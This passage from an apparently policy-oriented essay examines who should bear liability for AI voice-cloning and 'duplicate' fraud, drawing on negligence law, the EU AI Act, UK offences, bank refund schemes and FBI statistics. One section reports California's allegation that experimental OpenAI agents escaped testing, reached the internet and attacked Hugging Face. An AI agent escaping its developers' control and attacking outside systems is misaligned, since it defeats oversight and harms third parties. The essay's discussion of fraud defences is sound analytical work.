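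It still needs a way to tell what level is acceptable. Danaher and Nyholm say that the value and mitigation conditions together should ensure that a duplicate's benefits outweigh its harms, but they leave how to weigh them to future work. Simply adding up benefits and harms would also hide who gains and who loses. The firm earns a fee and the director saves time, while much of the risk falls on the clerk and on whoever loses money in a fraud.

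Under this condition, a developer has to consider harm to outsiders as well as customers, can't dismiss identity theft as speculative, and normally carries the burden for whatever it controls. But the condition does not specify which safeguards to build or when the developer should not sell the product.

### The five conditions and the executive's duplicate

The finance director's duplicate is a realistic case. Zoom, the video-call company, has announced plans for "digital twins" that would attend meetings in their users' place.

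She has consented, but the firm should check what she consented to. If it later lets the duplicate approve invoices as well as answer email, Danaher and Nyholm's principle would require it to ask her again. The firm should not make the duplicate a condition of her job, and she needs a way to have it deleted when she leaves. Her emails and meeting notes also contain other people's words, but the principle does not require those people's consent.

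The value condition is easy to meet, because the duplicate frees her from routine calls. The transparency condition is only partly met, because her colleagues know about the duplicate but a new supplier or a city official may not. It should therefore identify itself as a duplicate at the start of every call and in every email.

Danaher and Nyholm's main example of real presence is a marriage. Someone who sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening has missed the point of the conversation. Little of a finance director's routine work needs her presence in this way. But a company could extend the idea and require the director to approve large payments or negotiate contracts herself, because someone must be answerable for them.

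That leaves mitigation. Under the default, the firm has little duty to stop an outsider from making his own copy, beyond keeping him from using its product as a source. But it has a great deal of control over the authorised duplicate. To limit what a thief could do with a stolen password, it could require the director to separately confirm any new kind of instruction, and prevent the duplicate from changing payment details.

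The bribe is harder to prevent, because the wrongdoer is the original, and neither the consent condition nor the transparency condition stops her. Her gain from a corrupt contract fails the value condition for the same reason as the fraudster's profit, but the firm won't know about the gain in advance. The firm could record every instruction to the duplicate in a log that she can't erase. But she is also the customer, and may prefer a product without a log. Her employer may well benefit most from the duplicate, and could insist on the log and pay for it.

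Danaher and Nyholm judge a duplicate by the context in which someone uses it, so the firm doesn't need one rule for every use. The same duplicate could be permissible for a weekly budget call but not for a call to the city during a tender. The firm could build that distinction into the product by letting the construction company block the duplicate from contacting public officials while a bid is open.

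## Make developers answer for foreseeable misuse

Danaher and Nyholm's default bases a developer's burden on how much control it has over a duplicate. Another approach bases that burden on what the developer could have foreseen when it released the product. If a reasonable developer would expect thieves to use a voice-cloning service to impersonate people, the developer should take reasonable steps to prevent this, and compensate victims if it doesn't. This is milder than Dennett's strict liability, because a developer that took these steps would owe nothing.

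### The case for a duty

Although selling a voice-cloning service is not the same as committing fraud with it, people who create a danger usually have a stronger duty to guard against it than bystanders do. For example, workmen who dig a hole in the road have a duty to fence it off that passers-by do not have.

The developer also profits from the service, including from its dishonest customers. If it pays nothing towards the losses of fraud victims, the price of the service doesn't reflect the harm it does, and people buy too much of it. Profit alone is a weak reason to hold a developer responsible, because telephone companies also earn money from fraudulent calls. It doesn't apply to a university laboratory that gives its model away.

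A better reason is that the developer can see patterns of misuse. The clerk hears one call, but the developer of an online service can see that one account has cloned forty voices in an afternoon, or that a customer keeps generating sentences about urgent transfers. Banks and the police usually find out only after someone has lost money. This argument applies only while the developer runs the service itself, because it can't see what people do with a downloaded model.

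The developer can often prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever can avoid accidents at the lowest cost should bear the cost of them. A developer can build one identity check for all its customers, while thousands of companies would each have to train their own clerks. But sometimes the victim can prevent the harm for less. Requiring a second signature on large transfers costs a company very little and also protects it against fraud that doesn't use AI.

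### The criminal's free choice

The main objection is that the thief commits the crime, not the developer. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found that when someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation to do harm, both ordinary people and courts treat that act as the cause and look no further back. By this principle, a shop that sells a kitchen knife does not cause a stabbing committed with it. An outsider who clones a finance director's voice to steal money also acts freely and deliberately. Making the developer pay for the thief's decision would raise prices and add intrusive checks for honest customers.

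Blaming the developer doesn't have to partly excuse the thief, though some people also worry that it does. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount that the two must share, so a court can send the thief to prison and also order a careless developer to pay compensation.

Under negligence law, a person can be liable for carelessness that allows someone else to commit a crime. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper. A thief stole the owner's jewellery, and the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. The thief had acted freely, but the risk of theft was the reason for locking the door. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, contains a general rule to the same effect. If the likelihood of someone else's act is what makes conduct negligent, that act does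 not remove liability, even if it is a crime.

Still, courts generally look for something more than foreseeability, such as control over the danger, a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or a specific warning. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland, and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable because they had not known of earlier attempts to start fires there and had no general duty to stop strangers doing damage. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court decided that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The court found the connection between maker and shooter too remote because several sellers stood between them.

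The argument for a duty is therefore strongest when a thief takes over the finance director's authorised duplicate, because the firm that runs the duplicate also runs the login page the thief uses. It is weaker against a cloning service that an outside thief uses to copy her, because the service has no relationship with the construction company. But unlike the gun makers, the service deals directly with the thief and can close his account. A company that has published its model for download looks much more like the gun makers, because it can no longer stop the thief. A court could only ask whether the company should have released the model, or released it in that form. The default based on control would not allow even that question.

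### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

A duty to take reasonable care needs some way to decide which precautions are reasonable. The best-known test comes from Learned Hand, an American judge who in 1947 considered whether the owner of a barge had been negligent in leaving it without an attendant. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner was negligent if

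B < P × L.

He concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours. Few precautions prevent every accident, so the right side should be only the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

One safeguard for the finance director's duplicate requires her to confirm any new kind of instruction on her own phone before the duplicate acts on it. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

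Suppose the feature costs the firm $30 per duplicate per year. The director confirms 50 instructions a year at one minute each, which costs $75 if her time is worth $90 an hour. The total burden is $105. Without the feature, the yearly chance that a thief takes over the duplicate and obtains a payment is 1 in 1,000, and the average loss is $250,000. If the feature stops 80% of these thefts, it prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.001 × $250,000 = $200 a year. That is more than $105, so the firm should include it.

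Small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer.

| Assumptions (illustrative) | Loss prevented per year | Burden per year | Is the safeguard due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200 | $105 | Yes |
| Chance of theft is 1 in 3,000 | $67 | $105 | No |
| Chance is 1 in 1,000, but half the thieves it stops get the money another way | $100 | $105 | No |
| Same as the previous row, but she confirms only the 10 instructions a year that involve payments | $100 | $45 | Yes |

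The last row is probably the most useful to a developer, because a safeguard that is too expensive to apply to everything may be worth applying to payments alone.

The test is hard to apply because the firm doesn't know the probability, or how many thieves would find another way. Hand himself wrote two years later that probability and severity can hardly ever be estimated numerically. Still, the test improves on Danaher and Nyholm's word "appropriate", because it specifies what the firm should compare and gives a stranger's loss the same weight as the firm's own costs.

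Under a negligence rule, a firm may leave a risk in place when the precaution would cost more than it saves, and it owes nothing to the people who lose money, even though they gained nothing from the product. Strict liability would make the firm pay in those cases too, giving it a reason to charge more or sell fewer duplicates where no safeguard is worth its cost.

### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

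*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name, sets the intended purpose in its instructions and advertising. A voice-cloning company therefore can't exclude fraud from the definition by writing "for audiobooks only" on its website, because the definition covers foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose.

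The EU AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not exclude unlawful behaviour. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, also interprets the Act as requiring providers to assess what a malicious actor might do with a system. But the definition does not specify how likely or well known a misuse must be, and White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists the term among core concepts that the Act defines unclearly or not at all. Thieves using voice clones to request payments would surely count as foreseeable misuse, but it is less clear whether a director using her own duplicate to hint at a bribe would.

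The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk-management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use, then estimate the risks that may arise from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also study data from products already on the market, adopt measures against the risks, and test the product before release. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

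The duty to adopt measures refers only to the risks found in intended use, so a provider could argue that it must study misuse but need not act on it. The requirement that the overall remaining risk be acceptable probably defeats this argument. The list of risks also omits financial loss, although identity theft could fall under fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data and property.

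A much bigger limitation is that Article 9 applies only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. Euronews (2025) gives as examples analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. A duplicate that joins budget calls and answers routine email is not on the list, and neither is a general voice-cloning service. If the finance director had her duplicate screen job applicants, it would probably become high-risk, but because of its effect on the applicants rather than the danger that someone might steal it.

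The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, also postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For now, the AI Act's main contribution to this approach is its definition of foreseeable misuse. Article 9 rarely applies that definition to duplicates, but another law could.

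### Product liability and stolen money

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

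The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat AI developers as manufacturers. They also treat software as a product, even if customers only use it through the cloud. Information is not a product, so a fake recording would not count, but the program that made it could. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

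A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect, and a warning can't cure a defect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. But the recitals' examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. The recitals also describe foreseeable use, when explaining when courts should presume a defect, as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Fraud is predictable but unlawful, so a developer would have a good argument that its service isn't defective just because a customer used it to deceive someone.

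If a thief steals a duplicate by exploiting a security weakness that makes the product defective, the directive does not let the thief's role reduce the manufacturer's liability. The argument that the criminal's free choice excuses the developer is weakest in this case, because the developer should have fixed the weakness. A developer that still controls the software can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update.

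Defects in complex software are hard to prove, so the directive helps the claimant. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The presumption also applies if a product lacks a log that safety law requires. Developers can't use their terms and conditions to avoid liability.

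None of this helps most fraud victims, because the directive doesn't cover their kind of loss. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out the construction company. People can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The recitals exclude "pure economic loss", meaning lost money that does not result from one of these kinds of damage, and privacy violations that occur on their own. A pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice has suffered pure economic loss. If the fraud makes her ill, she might recover the cost of therapy, but not the money she sent, because the illness didn't cause her to lose it. To recover her savings, she would have to rely on other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

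The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would fill this gap. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". It would make a developer strictly liable if a defect makes its product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A claimant could also sue over a careless design, normally by showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A claimant might propose an alternative like the finance director's confirmation step.

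The bill requires the defect to be a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count, so a developer could again argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. It is also unclear whether the construction company could bring a case itself, because the bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, but its section on who can sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. The bill is still a proposal. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by mid-June 2026.

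Other American proposals would move the law in the opposite direction. Lawfare reports that the White House has asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this proposed protection to the laws that shield gun manufacturers. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws against fraud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that this leaves unclear when a duty to design a product safely becomes liability for what someone else does with it. If a state fined a cloning service for having no identity checks, the state and the service would disagree over whether the fine punished bad design or customers' crimes. According to Stan's *Senate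 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft from September 2026 would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws.

### Britain's failure-to-prevent offences

British law has a third model, which makes a company criminally liable for failing to prevent certain crimes. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for the organisation. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager knew about the bribe. The organisation has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

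Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence for fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, which are those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The associated person must intend to benefit the organisation or the clients it serves. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable prevention procedures, or if it was reasonable to have none.

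"Adequate" and "reasonable" are as vague as "appropriate", but companies have more help interpreting them. Government guidance on the Bribery Act sets out six principles, including risk assessment, checks on business partners, and regular review. Juries have also begun to apply the standard, and in 2018 one rejected the defence of Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment contractor that had general policies on honesty but none specifically on bribery.

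These offences already matter when the finance director uses her duplicate to offer the procurement officer a consultancy. She is an employee trying to win a contract for her company, so if British law applies, the construction company may be guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Procedures that covered her email but ignored an AI system that speaks for her would be hard to call adequate, so the company has a strong reason to insist on a log of her instructions and to block the duplicate from contacting officials during a tender.

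Neither offence makes a developer liable for its customers' crimes. An associated person is someone who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary. The director is a customer of the firm that sold the duplicate. She does nothing on its behalf, and it gains nothing from the contract. An outsider who clones a voice with an online service is likewise a customer of that service. Extending the offences to cover customers' crimes would be a new step.

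There is a reasonable case for requiring developers to take precautions against their customers' crimes. A developer could not avoid the duty by saying that the customer chose freely, because the offence would be the developer's own failure to prepare. A careful developer would know that good procedures protect it even when a fraud succeeds, which Dennett's strict liability would not offer. British law already requires banks to check their customers and report suspected money laundering, so a duty concerning customers' crimes would not be entirely unfamiliar.

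But the present offences hold a company liable partly because it stood to gain from the crime and could direct the person who committed it. A developer gains little more than a subscription fee from a dishonest customer and can't discipline her, though it can refuse to serve her. Under the proposed offence, a firm might also escape liability by writing impressive procedures that stop very few thieves. The offence also wouldn't affect developers outside the jurisdiction of British courts.

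### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, filed on 16 November 2026, may show how far courts will accept an argument from foreseeability, although it does not concern impersonation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

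California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, left out safeguards that its public models have, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The owners of the Scottish cinema were not held liable, partly because they had no such warning. If a court accepts California's reasoning, a voice-cloning company that has received many complaints about fraud would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the next one.

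California also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The clerk's employer could make a similar argument about voice cloning, but the comparison is imperfect because cloning services also benefit honest customers.

OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also quotes the company's objection that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair objection to suing only OpenAI, but it doesn't help the company argue that the problem was unforeseeable, since a problem known to every lab is easier to foresee.

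The case does not test the hardest part of the argument for a developer's duty, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no human criminal used them to cause the damage. California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence or product liability. It wants a court order against the practices, the return of lost money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI is more relevant to the problem of the criminal's free choice. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and Action News Jax reports that the complaint refers to two shootings. A gunman, like a fraudster, chooses to commit a crime. Makers of voice-cloning services would learn more from a ruling on whether that choice relieves OpenAI of liability than from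 anything the California court is likely to decide.

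## Punish wrongdoers and strengthen the institutions they attack

Fraud, identity theft and bribery were crimes long before anyone could clone a voice. Some people conclude that lawmakers should mostly avoid regulating cloning tools, and should instead punish those who commit the crimes and make banks, phone companies and employers harder to fool. Developers of cloning tools would have few duties to the public beyond those of any other software company.

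### The case for regulating conduct

Voice cloning has many legitimate uses. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress who had lost much of her speech to a neurological disease, addressed the House of Representatives through an AI copy of her earlier voice. Film companies can use cloning to dub actors into other languages in the actors' own voices. Comedians use it to parody politicians, and researchers such as Tang and Groh need it to test whether people can recognise clones. Unlike a law against fraud, restrictions on voice cloning affect all these people.

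The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, uses phishing emails as its main example. These emails lure readers to a malicious website or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. A model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, a real finance director might say "Please pay the new supplier before noon." Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where attackers use a model's output, such as the scanners that check incoming email.

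The comparison with email is imperfect, because a cloning service can at least ask whether the customer has permission to use the voice. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar case in a correction to their essay. A model can't determine whether the person in an intimate image consented, but they think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues more moderately that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system.

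Criminals can also switch tools. If one service checks its customers' identities, a thief can try another or download an open-weight model. A bank's controls work whichever tool the thief used, and even if he is just a good mimic. This is a strong argument for better controls at banks. It is a weaker argument against safeguards in the tools themselves, because these, like a ban, could still deter amateurs.

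Another objection concerns free expression. If people could forbid every realistic imitation of themselves, politicians could suppress parodies, and platforms that feared liability would remove anything doubtful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has opposed broad federal likeness bills partly for this reason. *Digital Replicas, Part I*, by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, likewise warns that platforms frightened of disinformation could filter so aggressively that they damage free expression. But Public Knowledge also wants Congress to legislate against harmful replicas, so it opposes only badly drawn rules. The objection has little force against rules aimed at fraud, because parody doesn't require tricking anyone into making a payment.

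### Blocking the steps of a fraud

To steal money with the finance director's cloned voice, the outsider has to reach the accounts clerk, convince her, get the payment through the company's approvals and collect the money before anyone notices. The company, its bank and its phone provider can make each step harder without recognising the fake voice.

Caller authentication makes it harder to call the clerk from a faked number. Phone companies in the United States and Canada attach a digital signature to many calls, which helps the receiving company check that the caller hasn't faked the number. The signature doesn't verify the caller's voice, so the outsider can still call from his own phone and say that the director's is broken.

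The clerk can defeat this excuse by hanging up and ringing the director on a number the clerk already has, not one the caller gave. She should do this for every such request, because a good imitation won't make her suspicious. The call must also reach the director herself. If a thief has taken over the director's authorised duplicate and it answers her phone, he will confirm his own request.

Two-person approval requires a second employee to release the payment from a separate login. The outsider then has to fool two people, one of whom hasn't heard the persuasive call. The second approval adds no protection if that employee approves whatever the first one sends.

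Banks can make it harder for fraudsters to collect the money. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether the payee name a customer enters for a euro transfer matches the receiving account. This catches a thief who gives a real supplier's name with his own account number, but not one who has opened an account in the name of an invented supplier. Banks can also delay unusual transfers, which gives the clerk time to speak to the real director. Under new EU rules described in The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a customer who raises a payment limit by phone or app would by default wait four hours for the change to take effect. A fraudster could then no longer persuade someone to raise the limit and empty the account in one call.

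Some banks let customers prove their identity by voice, so a thief with a cloned voice may be able to get into an account without having to persuade anyone. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. The remedy is for banks to stop using voices as passwords, as OpenAI recommended in 2024 when it described its own voice-cloning model.

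Payment controls do much less against bribery, because the director and the procurement officer may both want the deal. The city could record all calls with bidders, put two officials on each call, and bar those officials from working for the winning bidder for some years afterwards. Courts could also be sceptical when the director blames her software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. But that was a civil case about a careless answer, and to convict the director of bribery, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that she intended the offer.

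### Making banks, phone companies and platforms pay

Institutions have more reason to adopt such controls if they bear the losses. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, a crime known as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). They must refund up to £85,000 per claim but may deduct up to £100. The regulator lowered the limit from a planned £415,000 after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency, and a firm can refuse a customer who was complicit or particularly careless.

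In the first 18 months, firms returned 88% of the money lost in qualifying cases, according to figures the Payment Systems Regulator updated in July 2026. They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

The regulator also commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). In the scheme's first year, the monthly value of scams sent through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers, was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Refunds don't change the net benefit because they only move losses from customers to banks.

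The evaluation's most useful finding is that the scheme gave every receiving bank a new reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use to collect money, because the bank now owes half the refund. These accounts often belong to "mules", people who move money for criminals. Fraud also fell most at the firms with the highest rates before the scheme. Having to pay refunds seems to have influenced the banks more than the embarrassment of having their fraud figures published, which the regulator had begun doing a year before the scheme. Frontier Economics found little evidence that publishing the figures directly changed what firms did to prevent fraud.

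The size of the effect is uncertain, because the scheme applied to all firms at once, leaving no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the scheme. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025 and complains that "Only the banking sector reimburses victims, but this is not stopping fraud". This conflicts less than it seems to with Frontier Economics' figures, because Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, which can be much later if the victim was slow to realise that an investment was fake. But this explanation becomes less convincing with time. APP losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

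The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence for critics' prediction that a right to refunds would make customers reckless. This is only mildly reassuring, because Frontier Economics cites a survey in which just 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest couldn't have become reckless because of it.

Singapore bases liability on fault. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, gives banks, payment firms and mobile operators specific duties against phishing, such as sending customers alerts about transactions. A firm that breaches a duty bears the resulting loss. Fintech News Singapore calls this a "waterfall" approach, in which the bank is responsible first, then the phone company, and the customer bears the loss if both have met their duties. Each firm knows exactly what it must do but has little financial reason to do more. Mondo Visione records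 that in February 2026 the MP Gabriel Lam asked whether the government would review banks' responsibility for transactions that go through within seconds despite fraud alerts.

The framework covers only unauthorised transactions, meaning payments the customer did not make, so it excludes most frauds that use a cloned voice to persuade someone to pay. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam cases fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. It attributes the decline to several measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta, so the decline is poor evidence of the framework's own effect.

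The European Union's Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. The European Parliament was due to hold its final vote on 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. Banks would have to refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their own bank, unless the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would also require a bank to suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank doesn't, the payer would bear no loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. This rule refers to payers and not just consumers, so it might protect the construction company. However, a payment would not count as suspicious just because it is unusual.

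| Who loses the money, and how | UK | Singapore | EU (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pensioner sends savings after a call in her grandson's cloned voice | Refund up to £85,000 | No refund | No refund under the impersonation rule |
| A pensioner sends savings to someone posing as her bank | Refund up to £85,000 | No refund | Full refund |
| The construction company's clerk pays a fake supplier | No refund, because only very small businesses qualify | No refund | Possible refund if the bank ignored good reasons for suspicion |

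The EU rules would also require phone companies to take measures against faked caller numbers. Online platforms would have to repay banks for refunding fraud victims if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. This would give platforms a reason to act on reports, but not to look for scams that nobody has reported. The European Commission also accused Meta on 3 December 2026 of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

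None of the three schemes requires payment from the company whose software cloned the voice. The British results suggest that firms do more to stop fraud once they share the losses, and the same might be true of cloning services. But the cloning service is harder to identify than the bank that received the money, which appears in the payment record. A victim who remembers a phone call usually can't tell which software produced the voice.

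### Whether companies recognise the danger

Institutions under attack can defend themselves better if they know about the threat. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 large companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 29% acknowledged AI-enabled fraud and scams, as did an estimated 11% of the largest 1,000. Even among the top 100 companies in sectors that experts judged extremely vulnerable to this risk, only 49% mentioned it.

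Readers can't reliably tell whether a company has strict payment controls from whether its annual report discusses AI fraud. The category is also broad, since it includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 reported some measure against AI risks but rarely linked it to a particular risk. The study therefore can't show how many companies would stop the outsider's call, but it does show that customers and regulators often can't tell from public documents whether a company is prepared.

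### Harm that a refund does not repair

A construction company can train its clerks and require a second signature, but a grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson begging for bail money has no colleague to approve the payment, and the caller will probably tell her to keep it secret. She can call her grandson or ask for a code word, but she has to remember to do so in a panic. The bank's checks are therefore more important for families, and the gap in the EU's refund rule is more serious. The Portugal Brief reports a police warning that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts, which scammers use to ask victims' families for money, have nearly tripled in Portugal since September.

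Even Narayanan and Kapoor, prominent critics of model-level safety, concede that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society", because everyone has to learn to doubt realistic images and video. They think developers should bear some of this burden, and they want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

Refunds also leave the thief with the money unless the police catch him, which is difficult if he calls from abroad. But in a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator, victims who got a refund were more likely than others to say they trusted their bank more after the fraud. The person whose voice the thief copied has usually made no payment, so gets no refund. A refund also doesn't help the finance director if her colleagues now hesitate when she makes a real urgent request.

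Bribery may leave no fraudulent payment to refund. If the procurement officer gives the contract to the director's company in return for a later consultancy, the city may get a worse building at a higher price, and an honest competitor loses the work. The city might be able to cancel the contract once the bribe is discovered, but the building may be half finished by then. Faked evidence of a bribe can do equally lasting damage. If an official loses an election because of a fabricated recording, convicting the forger a year later will not put the official back in office.

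## How much harm do duplicates add?

A developer's duty to prevent fraud or bribery is easier to justify if its products cause crimes that would not otherwise happen. The added risk of duplicates is the harm expected when they are available minus the harm expected if they were not. Nobody can observe the world without duplicates, so researchers have to estimate the added risk by combining evidence from crime statistics, individual cases and experiments.

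### What the FBI's figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses | Who or what the thief might copy |
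|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | A celebrity or executive the victim has never met, or nobody |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | A boss or colleague, sometimes only in writing |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | An invented partner, or a relative in trouble |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | An official, real or invented |
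| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million | Personal details, not necessarily a voice or face |
| All other listed types | 7,659 | $108.5 million | Varies |
| Missing from the breakdown | 8,868 | $94.8 million | Unknown |

The figures link very little of this money to copies of people the victims knew. Such copies are most likely to appear in business email compromise, in which a thief poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, and in "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who needs money urgently. The FBI reports just over $5 million in losses from distress scams but doesn't make clear whether all of them involved AI. Together the two categories total about $35 million, or 4% of the AI-related losses and less than 0.2% of all reported losses.

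A more generous count would include all the losses in the table's rows for business email compromise, romance scams, government impersonation and identity theft. That gives $58 million, or 6.5% of the AI-related losses. Adding all the losses missing from the breakdown raises the total to $153 million, still under 1% of everything victims reported losing.

Copies of strangers may do much more damage. The FBI describes investment scams that use generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives as fake endorsements. It also describes scammers who use AI only to hold thousands of differently worded conversations, without copying anyone. The $632 million covers both, and the report doesn't separate them, so duplicates of famous people could account for most of the AI-related losses or only a small part.

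### Why the count could be too low or too high

Victims who never suspect that a voice was cloned won't mention AI in a complaint, and many victims don't complain at all. Total losses to investment scams exceeded $8 billion, while losses to those mentioning AI came to $632 million. The FBI infers from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. It may well be right, but the gap doesn't show this, because the numbers would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

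The AI-related category also includes cases where AI played no part, because a complaint is counted if it mentions AI. For example, a complaint from someone who lost money on a worthless platform that advertised "AI trading" would count, even if the thieves wrote every message themselves.

Suppose reports undercount AI-related fraud, and for every business that mentioned AI, nine others were deceived with AI without noticing its use and lost as much on average. Even then, AI-related losses from business email compromise would be about $300 million, roughly a tenth of the $3.05 billion that businesses and individuals lost to this crime.

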